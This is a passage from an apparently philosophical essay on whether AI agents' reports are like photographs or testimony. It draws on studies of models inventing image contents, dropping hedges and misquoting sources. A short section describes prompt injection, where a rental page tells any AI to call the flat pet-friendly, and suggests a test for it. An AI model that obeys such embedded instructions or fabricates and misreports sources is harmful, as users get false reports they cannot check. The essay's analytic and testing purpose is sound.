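gap = (share of erased images answered "absent") − (share of control images answered "absent"),

where referring the case also counts as "absent".

The clinic could calculate the same score from 100 logs with warm readings. In one copy of each log, it would replace the warm readings with normal ones. In a second copy, it would replace the same number of normal readings with different normal ones. If the agent reported "in range" for 70 of the first copies and 20 of the second, the score would be 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. An agent that always reported "in range" would score zero, and so would one that said "in range" whenever it detected an edit.

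Nine commercial models answered correctly on 82.9 to 88.8 per cent of the original lesion images, but they still reported the finding on 41.1 to 61.6 per cent of the images from which it had been erased. Their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. On images from other sources, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are among the strongest models available, reported 31.5 to 42.3 per cent of the erased findings.

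Some erasures may have left part of the lesion behind, in which case the models were right to report it. Specialists examined 36 erased images and judged 20 to be free of the finding. On those 20, the nine models still reported it 43.3 per cent of the time. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 32 to 56 per cent, but leftover traces do not explain the whole effect.

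Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited in this way, and it reported only 9.6 per cent of the erased findings. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames. Each pair came from one patient's colonoscopy, and only one of the two frames showed a polyp. On these pairs, the trained model did no better than the original model. An agent that passes a source-swapping test on edited logs might therefore fail on logs from real nights, which differ in less controlled ways.

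The photograph view's prediction fails in a large share of cases. But these results don't support the claim that the models ignore the image, since their answers did change for many of the erased lesions. How much an answer depends on its source varies with the model and the question.

### Documents that contradict what a model learned

Agents work mostly with text, where the equivalent experiment gives a model a passage that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) did this in *From Evidence to Belief* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. They asked the models questions from three collections, sometimes with a helpful passage and sometimes with a version that contradicted it.

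On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o was right 94 per cent of the time with no passage, 96 per cent with the helpful passage and 86 per cent with the contradictory one. A model that followed the contradictory text would have given the original answer much less often, although a contradicted sentence doesn't always point to a different answer. GPT-4o seems to have answered mostly from what it had learned.

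School arithmetic problems gave a different result. GPT-3.5 solved 7.8 per cent of them without an explanation, 95.1 per cent with a correct one and only 2.3 per cent with a contradictory one. Its average stated confidence rose from 74 per cent without an explanation to 93 per cent with the contradictory one, which suggests that it adopted the faulty reasoning. The model had no ready answers of its own to these problems. A passage therefore seems to have more influence where the model's expectations are weak.

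It is sensible for an agent to resist a false passage when answering a question about the world, but it is a fault when reporting what the passage contains. If a landlord's page gives a deposit of €3,000, which is probably a typing error, the tenant needs to know that the page gives that figure. An agent that silently reports €300 may be right about the flat, but it has misreported the page and removed her reason to phone and ask.

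*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) is closer to the tenant's situation, because its questions concern what a document shows. UML diagrams are drawings that programmers use to plan software. An arrow from "Elephant" to "Mammal" means elephants are a kind of mammal. The researchers reversed such arrows and kept everything else the same, so the correct answer to "Does Elephant inherit from Mammal?" became "No". They also drew versions with initials in place of names, to distinguish models that follow their expectations from models that cannot read arrows.

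The accuracy of eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, fell by an average of 33.48 percentage points when the arrows were reversed. The closed model GPT-5.4 did about as well on both versions, scoring 90.73 per cent on the normal diagrams and 91.10 per cent on the reversed ones. Its accuracy fell to 86.05 per cent on reversed diagrams with three names in a chain. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 65.41 per cent on those, down from 97.95 per cent on normal diagrams with two names.

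This is the best result so far for the photograph view, since it shows that a capable model can follow a simple document against a strong expectation. The tenant's page is also simple, so a capable model may be less likely to misreport it than the animal pictures suggest. But the expectation regained some influence when the researchers added one more name and one more arrow, and real web pages contain far more than that.

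### Requests about a missing source

The most extreme version of the test removes the source. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without any images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the non-existent images, including number plates and expiry dates, without any sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the sort that testers commonly use, most models did this 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

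The researchers called such a description a mirage. It can be correct, which makes it hard to detect. On six widely used tests of visual understanding, models were 70 to 80 per cent as accurate without the pictures as with them. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. Using only regularities in the questions, this model beat every leading model on new questions from the same collection, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

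*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) explains why training allows a model to ignore images. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer, and a model that ignores images can still learn how often each answer goes with each kind of question. It loses at most the information that the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. This loss is small if the question already makes the answer predictable.

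The same argument works for a web page. Suppose 95 per cent of listings that name a pet deposit allow dogs. A model that uses only this frequency has an average loss of about 0.29 bits (the usual unit of information) per answer, while one that reads every page perfectly has a loss of zero. If only half of such listings allowed dogs, a model that ignored the page would have a loss of one bit. Training therefore rewards reading the least when most pages are alike, which is also when an unusual page will surprise the user.

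Ahmed and colleagues also give the source-swapping test a mathematical form. They define the grounding of a model as

*G* = the average of KL( *p*(answer | question, image) ‖ *p*(answer | question, other image) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. *G* is zero only if swapping the image never changes the probabilities of the answers. A positive *G* does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that gave a different wrong answer for every image would also have a positive *G*.

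Models are also rarely trained on questions whose image is missing, so they don't learn how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it had been given the most likely image for the question. People tend to photograph and publish what is noteworthy, so that image is often alarming. This would explain why the invented diagnoses in Asadi and colleagues' experiment were so often serious diseases.

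Later tests give lower rates, though their questions differ too much for an exact comparison. For *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11,700 requests for a diagnosis from a scan or skin picture, each falsely stating that an image was attached. According to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, the models invented a diagnosis for about 18 per cent of the requests and declined the rest.

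The invented diagnoses depended on who the patient was supposed to be. Claude declined every request about a "skin mole" that did not describe the patient. When the writer began by saying he was a 65-year-old white man, Claude named melanoma, a skin cancer, in 94 answers out of 100. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 per cent of its answers about the chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients. Both diseases are more common in those groups, so the answers contain some information about populations but none about the patient's skin or lungs.

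Developers run similar tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's published evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set has prompts that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled blanks, and the other has prompts that call for tools the model doesn't have. One of the rates the guide gives for not making things up is 84.8 per cent.

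Training can reduce the problem further. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline when the image was blank or was the wrong one. Before training, the models answered anyway 45 to 88 per cent of the time, and training cut this to 3 to 18 per cent. But training also made the models sometimes refuse to answer about valid images, and one model's rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent across four training runs.

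Most of the remaining errors involved the wrong image of the expected type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The same contrast is sharper in the nine commercial models in the lesion experiment, which never reported a finding on a plain grey image but reported about half of the erased findings. So it is a good sign if the tenant's agent reliably reports that a page failed to load, but she can infer little from this about whether it will notice one unusual phrase on a page that did load, or notice that it has loaded the page for the flat next door.

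### Evidence from inside the models

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, it may not have registered the extra leg, or it may have registered the leg without that affecting its report. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the number of legs from the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that first processes the picture. The probe was right 95.26 per cent of the time. Outside researchers can run such probes only on models whose internals are public, which excludes the five commercial models, so the comparison with those models' 2.12 per cent accuracy is only suggestive. A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the rest of the model can use it.

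Alzahrani and colleagues also intervened on attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when it computes the next token. In one model, the tokens for the parts to be counted received 35.2 per cent more attention on average when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. The researchers then increased the attention to those parts in fourteen models, without adding any information, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points. The gain is modest, and they obtained it by choosing the best of twelve settings for each model, but it suggests that some of the correct counts were available but unused.

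In Wilson's terms, the register was often good, but the rendering discarded part of it. The front end of such a model is arguably like a camera, while the later stages are more like someone who glances at the photograph, recognises a dog and describes dogs in general.

It is harder to tell from a model's internal activity whether a particular correct answer came from the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, then looks in that activity for signs of answers that did not need the image. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a model may give the same answer both times and still have used the image when it had one.

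### Whether a learned expectation is a belief

These results bear on Walton's second condition, that what a photograph shows depends on its object, but not by way of anyone's beliefs. No person forms a view of the page before the tenant reads about it, so a defender of the photograph view could claim that agent reports meet this condition. But if a model's expectation that dogs have four legs is a belief, then a belief comes between the source and the report.

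The main reason to call the system's expectation a belief is that it functions as one. Abell distinguishes two ways of drawing a mountain. An artist can look closely and draw the features they see, or can recognise a mountain and draw the usual formula for one. In the second case, she notes, the formula depends on what the artist believes the object is. The models seem to have answered by formula when shown the altered pictures. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models gave the usual answer because they recognised the animal in the picture.

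Some philosophers treat belief as a degree of confidence that should respond to evidence, and Kim and colleagues used this definition. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Supporting passages raised the models' confidence. Contrary passages reliably lowered it only in GPT-4o, and only when the researchers measured confidence by asking the model to state it. Irrelevant passages also lowered confidence. By this standard the models have something partly like beliefs, and their failures are only weak evidence against this because people often break the same rules.

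Developers also use the language of belief. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent models to follow instructions to assert "claims it knows to be false". A company's choice of words is weak evidence, but the phrase describes a difference between what a model asserts under pressure and what it would otherwise report. When people show such a difference, we normally explain it by saying that they don't believe what they are saying.

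On the other side, a belief should not disappear because someone uses a near-synonym. Claude named melanoma in 94 out of 100 answers about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. A doctor who believed the patient had melanoma would not give up the diagnosis because someone said "lesion" instead of "mole". GPT-5.4 was steadier. Its most common diagnosis for an older woman with brown skin appeared in 62 per cent of answers with one word and 65 per cent with the other.

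Of the 94 melanoma answers, 62 also contradicted themselves. The explanatory text stated that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. It is hard to say what the model believed about the patient in those cases. The contradiction also matters in practice, because another program might read only the diagnosis field.

Another argument for "no" is that a process can have habits without beliefs. Samsung's phones add learned detail to photos of the moon, but few people would say the phones believe the moon has craters. Walton himself accepted that doodles made while the doodler thinks of something else may be independent of belief. Abell supports this with an experiment on an optical illusion in which two discs of the same size look different. People misjudge the sizes, yet when they reach for the discs, their fingers open to the correct width. Information can therefore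 guide a person's hand without passing through their conscious beliefs. A learned expectation might similarly shape a sentence without being a belief.

However, this does not give the photograph view enough support. Abell points out that an automatic doodle of a crime scene would be poor evidence even though no belief shaped it. Independence from belief mattered for the explorer's photographs because it protected viewers from his mistakes. An agent's user has no such protection if a learned expectation can put "allowed" into the report where the page has "considered", whether or not that expectation counts as a belief.

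We can therefore restate the condition without mentioning belief. The report should depend on the source in a way that nothing else in the process can override. A film camera in good order meets this condition for shape. Current models meet it for some questions and not for others, and the source-swapping test can show which. This version of the condition seems the best option for someone who has to rely on reports, since the tests are the same however we answer the question about belief.

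Whether the system's expectations are beliefs still matters for classifying its reports. If they are, then by Magnus's test the reports they shape belong with paintings and blueprints, and defenders of the testimony view no longer have to explain how something without beliefs can testify. If they aren't, the reports are still mechanical, but in the same way as the phone's picture of the moon.

If reasoning with a model corrected its errors better than adjusting its input did, that would suggest the model is more like a witness than an instrument. Alzahrani and colleagues tried both. Warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised accuracy by 4.3 points, the same gain as blurring the background. Letting four models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points. Neither approach came close to closing the gap, so the comparison favours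 neither side.

### Pages that address the agent

Besides the system's expectations, text in the source can distort a report. A camera records a notice that forbids photography as it would any other notice. But an agent receives a page's text and its user's instructions in the same form, as tokens in one context, so a sentence on the page that addresses the agent can act as an instruction. For example, a rental page might tell any AI system to describe the flat as suitable for pets. A human go-between would probably mention that line to the tenant as a curiosity or a reason for suspicion. An agent might follow it, and its report would change even though the page's information about dogs for human readers had not. Words that aren't addressed to anyone can also have too much influence. In the Tow Center's tests, Grok identified a photograph of floods in Valencia as Venice, partly because someone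 in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. To check for this weakness, a tester can add a sentence that should make no difference, leave the rest of the page unchanged, and see whether the report stays the same.

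## What reports get wrong and leave out

The errors agents make on ordinary pages can help us classify their reports, because cameras and human witnesses tend to go wrong in different ways. Photographs blur, leave out whatever is outside the frame and make similar-looking things hard to tell apart. People who retell something drop qualifications, merge separate facts and skip what seemed unimportant to them.

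### Walton's describing machine

Walton's imaginary machine that prints descriptions of scenes fails his third condition for seeing, because its readers may confuse things that look nothing alike, such as a house and a hearse. Abell restates the condition as requiring that seeing preserve the real similarities between things.

Magnus observes that the machine Walton imagined now exists. An agent that describes a screenshot is one example. He also found Walton's word confusions in programs that do the reverse, turning text into pictures. They may draw fruit when someone asks for an orange colour scheme. When he asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture looked little like Lincoln. His earlier blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*, reports that a request for "Karl Marks" produced a street scene and a jar of ointment, among other things.

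Walton's condition is about the mistakes readers make, while Magnus's examples are mistakes the program makes. Every written report fails Walton's condition, however accurate it is. With the fridge log, for example, a reader may take 8.6 for 6.8, whereas someone looking at a chart of the same readings is more likely to take 8.1 for 7.9. That doesn't make the log a poor record. Walton's condition therefore explains why the nurse doesn't see the fridge through the agent's report, but it is little help in deciding whether to believe the report. For that, she needs to know what mistakes the agent makes.

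### Errors of sound, appearance and meaning

Current systems confuse similar words, especially when they work from speech. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe using an AI scribe at a hospital in Amsterdam. The program listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It turned one drug name, "pantoprazole", into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and another, "nebivolol", into a remark that the patient reported no fun. Meijer and de Jong write that no human scribe would make the first substitution.

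It is harder to tell when an agent has misread what it saw. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes an AI scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. It recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg and the combined drug dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin. The scribe may have misread a label, misheard the speaker, or filled in a familiar product.

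When the source is text, the errors are often errors of meaning. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives the example of a research paper whose method guarded against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it comes in the order. A model's summary of the paper replaced this with verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers. Both terms name faults in how judges compare answers, though they don't look or sound alike.

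Journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found similar errors in chatbots' answers about the news. In one example from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the search assistant Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it. Google's Gemini said that a new law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned only selling and supplying them.

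Writing "allowed" for "considered case by case" is an error of the same kind. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten categories. The tenant's report would belong under "omission of qualifiers", which covers summaries that make a tentative claim definite by dropping a hedge. Errors like this are hard to notice. The tenant would have noticed a word that made no sense in a listing, but "allowed" is a word she expects to find there.

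People drop hedges too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Some notes recorded a doctor's tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", as a definite diagnosis. This gives some support to the testimony view's claim that the tenant's agent made the kind of mistake a human reader might make.

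An error of meaning, such as confusing two related words, doesn't show that the agent understood the page. Words with related meanings tend to occur in similar sentences, so a model that has learned which words go together could confuse them without understanding either. A single system can also make different kinds of error at different stages. In an AI medical scribe, speech recognition may garble a drug's name before the language model receives the text, and the language model may then turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one. A doctor can check the drug names against the patient's prescriptions, but has to compare the claims with what the speakers meant.

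### Reliability and richness

Two reports can be equally free of false statements, yet one may be far more useful because it contains more information. Abell separates these two qualities in her account of photographs. She calls a picture-making process reliable if people are likely to form true beliefs from its pictures, and a picture rich if viewers can learn about many features of its object by looking at it.

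Abell decides what counts as a feature by asking what would have changed the picture. A portrait carries information about the shape of a single hair on the sitter's head if bending that hair would have altered the portrait. If only baldness would have altered it, the portrait carries information only about whether she had hair.

Reliability and richness both vary with the kind of feature. Black-and-white film is reliable and rich about shape but not about colour. How much of each someone needs depends on their purpose. A person who wants to know whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground needs reliability above all, while a detective looking for clues in a picture of a crime scene needs both. The nurse needs only a reliable answer if she asks whether the fridge stayed within its temperature range. If she has to decide whether the vaccines are still usable, she also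 needs to know how warm the fridge got and for how long.

Photographs are usually richer than handmade pictures because most cameras record all parts of a scene at once. A person drawing has to add features one at a time, so each detail takes more time, and the scene may change before the drawing is finished. Abell adds that a slow process matters less when a machine does the work. Some astronomical cameras also record a scene bit by bit, but nobody has to draw each part.

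An agent writes its report one token at a time, and in this respect it works like someone drawing. But it is also automatic and could easily copy out all 144 readings. It leaves most out because the nurse wants a short report.

A report that says only whether the temperature stayed in range all night loses a very large amount of information. Even if we note only whether each reading was above 8 °C, there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible logs of 144 readings, but only two possible reports. A slightly longer report, such as "three readings above 8 °C between 03:15 and 03:25, peak 9.1 °C", would let the nurse tell apart many more kinds of night and would still fit on one line.

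A rich record can be hard to use. Abell's example is a colour negative, which a lawyer would not hand to a jury. The raw log has the same problem. The nurse could find the three warm readings by reading every line, but a chart would be faster. The capture of a web page may be even harder to use if most of it is navigation links. A summary makes the information usable, as a print does, but it may lose more detail, since a good print keeps most of what is in the negative.

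A photograph records everything in view at once, so people can also learn from what it doesn't show. If a sharp, well-lit photograph of a hallway shows no dog, there was no dog in plain view in that part of the hallway. A summary that doesn't mention dogs is much weaker evidence, because its author may have left them out. So if the agent's report to the tenant doesn't mention a limit on the dog's size, she can conclude that the page has none only if the agent would have reported one.

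### False statements in ordinary summaries

The most detailed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), three commercial AI scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations. Some of the consultations were recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients, others were American, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model searched every note for errors and proposed thousands. The researchers then told two models to reject any proposed error if they could reasonably defend the note, and a third settled disagreements.

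By this strict standard, 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one error. The figure falls to 24.8 per cent if we exclude invented dates and patient identity details, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not have needed to invent. Of the 618 errors that the models confirmed, 33.5 per cent misstated something in the consultation and 29.3 per cent were additions. Some notes recorded tests as done when the doctor had only planned them. On one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination would normally be done at this point but was impossible by phone, yet the note included a physical examination that described the patient's rash.

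Two clinicians checked samples of the upheld errors and agreed with 32 of 33. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be real, so the strict standard misses some. When the researchers had the same model review part of the material again with a more lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors it upheld rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error, so an error rate for summaries means little unless we know what counted as an error.

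A comparison with human notes avoids part of this problem, because the same raters can judge both. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes 18 pairs of notes, each with one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored lower than the clinicians' for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). In Abell's terms, they were richer and slightly less reliable. Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive. Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison of eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers, in which thirty raters who didn't know which notes were by AI scored the AI notes lower on every measure.

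In a study by the EBU and BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, then rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Twenty per cent had a significant problem with accuracy, and 14 per cent gave too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer.

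The assistants did much worse on harder questions. Leaving aside problems with sources, 47 per cent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing, and the assistants often mixed articles from different dates. A tenant whose agent reports stable facts well, such as floor area, therefore has little evidence of how well it reports changing ones, such as availability.

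The study was partly a follow-up to the BBC's own test, which used answers from December 2024. Among answers the BBC rated, the share with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds, and the share with inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough because some of the assistants in the first round were paid versions. The models behind the 2025 answers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now long out of date, so we can't take the percentages as current. The journalists didn't rate human answers to the same questions.

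In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether language models' summaries of scientific papers drew broader conclusions than the papers themselves. For example, a trial's finding that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged patients might become "the drug lowers blood pressure." The researchers examined almost 5,000 summaries from ten models and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73 per cent of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

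Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human summaries of the same papers, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. They describe this as nearly five times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 20 per cent of the human summaries had contained such a generalisation, the models' share would have been about 55 per cent, which is less than three times as high. People make this error too, but the models made it much more often.

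Two other results are harder to fit with the idea of a careful witness. Newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, and asking for accuracy made the summaries less reliable. Healthcare in Europe quotes Peters as warning that people who tell ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies may expect a more reliable summary. We would expect a human assistant to take more care after such a request.

Whether a broad summary is false also depends partly on who reads it. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" does not specify how many people benefit. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A summary that a specialist reads correctly may therefore mislead a patient. Similarly, a letting agent might take "dogs allowed" to mean "subject to the usual approval", but the tenant did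 not.

### Omissions

A report can mislead without containing anything false. If the agent had written only "€300 deposit for dogs", the tenant would probably still have concluded that the landlord accepts dogs. The statement is true, but it leaves out that accepting a dog is at the landlord's discretion, and most people would assume the agent would have mentioned such a condition.

In some tests, omissions are the main problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models with questions about papers on how microbes may cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements in 75 answers, but the researchers counted 68 omissions. It also included 51 pieces of information from the papers that the experts' answers left out. Some of the omissions may therefore reflect different judgments about what was worth including.

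Estimates of how common omissions are in AI scribes' notes vary between studies. Omissions made up 23.1 per cent of the errors that Fox and colleagues upheld in their census of notes, but 54 to 86 per cent of errors in earlier studies with human reviewers. The results are closer when we compare the share of notes with omissions. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 notes that a scribe had drafted for them and reported accidental omissions in 18 per cent. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 per cent of the notes they studied.

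Researchers disagree partly because every summary is supposed to leave something out. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, contrasts transcribing speech faithfully with writing a clinical record, which requires judging what to leave out. If an agent leaves out the parking rules on a rental page, that counts as an omission only if the tenant has a car. So we can't count omissions without deciding what the reader needed to know, whereas a false statement like "in range all night" is false for every reader.

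A photographer also leaves things out by choosing where to point the camera, but the edge of the picture shows where the record stops. An agent's summary of half a page can look the same as a summary of the whole page.

Other AI models are poor at finding omissions. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. They gave the notes and the transcript to a second model acting as a judge and recorded how often it scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The researchers attribute this to an omission leaving no text for the judge to point at.

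Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. The better of two methods flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones, so it still missed most of the incomplete notes. The nurse can use the same idea by asking an agent "Did any reading go above 8 °C?" instead of "How did the night go?", which lets the agent leave out the warm readings.

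A form with fixed fields also has a separate space for each item, which may be why the scribe that used video omitted so little when it recorded medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. But when a form requires an entry, an omission can become a false statement. For example, the scribe recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

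### Sources, corrections and exact wording

Reynolds predicts that training preserves general patterns in text more consistently than particular records. A model can learn what a citation looks like and which claims usually go together without retaining who said something, the exact words they used, or whether anyone later corrected it. People need these details to check a claim, and Reynolds expects retrieval to help especially with them.

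Software package names are a good test of the first part, because a name that is almost right is useless. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages that five recent models mentioned did not exist. The best rate was almost the same as the best model's in 2024, although models have become much better at programming since then. This fits the prediction that exact names are fragile. Still, about 95 per cent or more of the names were real, and Reynolds accepts that many particular strings survive training.

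The news assistants could consult their sources on the web, but they still misquoted some of them. The EBU and BBC found significant quotation errors in 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations. In one answer, Perplexity preserved the general meaning of a British union leader's statement and the figure of £8,000, but changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and "no mitigation" to "without any compensation" while keeping the quotation marks.

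In the same study, 31 per cent of answers had significant problems with sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim, compared with 20 per cent for accuracy. Most of the difference comes from Gemini, which had sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers. Copilot and Perplexity each had them in 15 per cent, lower than their rates of inaccuracy. The loss of information about sources therefore seems to depend more on how a company builds its assistant than on any general tendency of language models.

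The clinical notes are closest to the work of an agent that has the whole source in front of it, but Fox and colleagues found notes that misstated where information came from. One recorded a temperature the patient had taken at home as one measured during the consultation, and got the number wrong. Some notes also left out corrections. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, yet notes from two of the three scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied.

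Reynolds's prediction is about what survives training, so these notes don't test it directly. But they suggest that a system can lose the same kinds of detail when it condenses a source it has just received. The tenant's agent, for example, dropped "case by case" although it had the page. If so, retrieval is a less complete remedy than the prediction might suggest.

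## Whether anyone answers for a report

If a friend had read the rental page and told the tenant that dogs were allowed, she could ask him why he left out "case by case", and he would owe her an answer. If she had relied on a blurred photograph of the page, she might blame the camera, but nobody would have broken their word to her. Many accounts of testimony require someone who takes responsibility for the statement, while the photograph and trace views require only a process that works. A mediator is responsible for repeating the landlord's words correctly, but not for whether they are true.

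### Giving one's word

In two 2005 papers, the philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman argued that this responsibility is central to testimony. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something gives them a reason to believe it by taking responsibility for its truth. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. A hearer who accepts the invitation doesn't first need a record of how often the speaker has been right, as long as the speaker is in fact trustworthy and nothing suggests otherwise.

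Moran contrasts telling with giving evidence, using two cases from the philosopher Paul Grice. In one, somebody shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, somebody draws him a picture of the same thing. Mr X could learn what happened from the photograph even if he found it on the pavement, but he learns it from the drawing only if he takes the person who drew it to be telling him something.

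Evidence also tends to lose its value when somebody has arranged it, as when a burglar plants a footprint to mislead the police. But a statement counts as telling someone something only because the speaker makes it deliberately. A night worker who mumbles "the fridge was fine" in his sleep may give the nurse some evidence, but he hasn't told her anything.

The assurance view therefore requires more of a testifier than Lackey's statement view, which requires only that their words be reliable. Lackey objects that assurance makes no difference to what a hearer can know. Suppose the night worker, now awake, tells the nurse that the fridge was fine, and a cleaner overhears. Nobody gave the cleaner any assurance, yet he seems to have as good a reason as the nurse to believe it.

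Defenders of the assurance view reply that the nurse can do things the cleaner can't. If a doctor challenges her, she can refer him to the night worker, and if the vaccines are spoiled, she can complain that the night worker misled her. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens after a mistake. Responsibility makes a statement more likely to be true only because people who expect to answer for mistakes usually take more care, and the cleaner can rely on that care too. Similarly, a user of an agent might have good evidence that its report is true but nobody to hold responsible if it is false.

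### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, from which we work things out. A guest who arrives in a wet coat is a source of information about the weather, and becomes an informant when she says it is raining. Miranda Fricker later used the distinction to describe how we can wrong someone by treating them as only a source when they could inform us.

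*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people ordinarily treat AI systems as informants. People object to a system's answers, accept its retractions as corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive, but they don't argue with a thermometer. Companies encourage this treatment by building systems that converse and apologise. Petruzella presents the way people treat AI systems as an observation that readers can check against their own habits, and uses it to argue that people should not dismiss what these systems say about their inner states while trusting them on everything else.

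The observation seems right, but treating something as an informant doesn't make it one. Suppose the nurse finds the warm readings and complains, and the agent replies, "You're right, three readings were above 8 °C." If it would have agreed just as readily when she was wrong, its retraction is no evidence about the fridge. A colleague who retracts a report will probably also look more carefully tomorrow. An agent that starts each job without any record of the last one won't, unless someone changes the system or stores the correction where it will be used.

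### The agent, the user and the maker

Goldberg, whom Freiman quotes, holds that when a computer gives false information we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, "but not the computer itself". An agent has no reputation of its own to protect and can't compensate the tenant for a second month's rent. She can stop using it, just as she could stop using a faulty thermometer.

The user can answer to other people for a report. If the nurse copies "in range all night" into the clinic's records and signs the entry, she has told her colleagues that the fridge stayed in range, and they can hold her to it. Her colleagues then have someone to ask, but the nurse can't reassure herself by signing.

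The people who built the system or put it into service could still answer for a report through proxy assertion, in which one party asserts something through another. When a press officer announces that a minister will resign, the minister has committed herself, even if she never saw the exact words, because she authorised the press officer to speak for her and the audience knows it. The philosopher Philip Nickel applied this idea to software in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), proposing that law or convention could assign responsibility for a system's speech to someone else.

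Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live speaker making a statement when there isn't one. Freiman notes that Fricker still accepts that a passenger who discovers this has reason to believe the announcement. The idea of proxy assertion also explains why the railway company is responsible for the announcement, since the company uses the recording to tell passengers about its trains.

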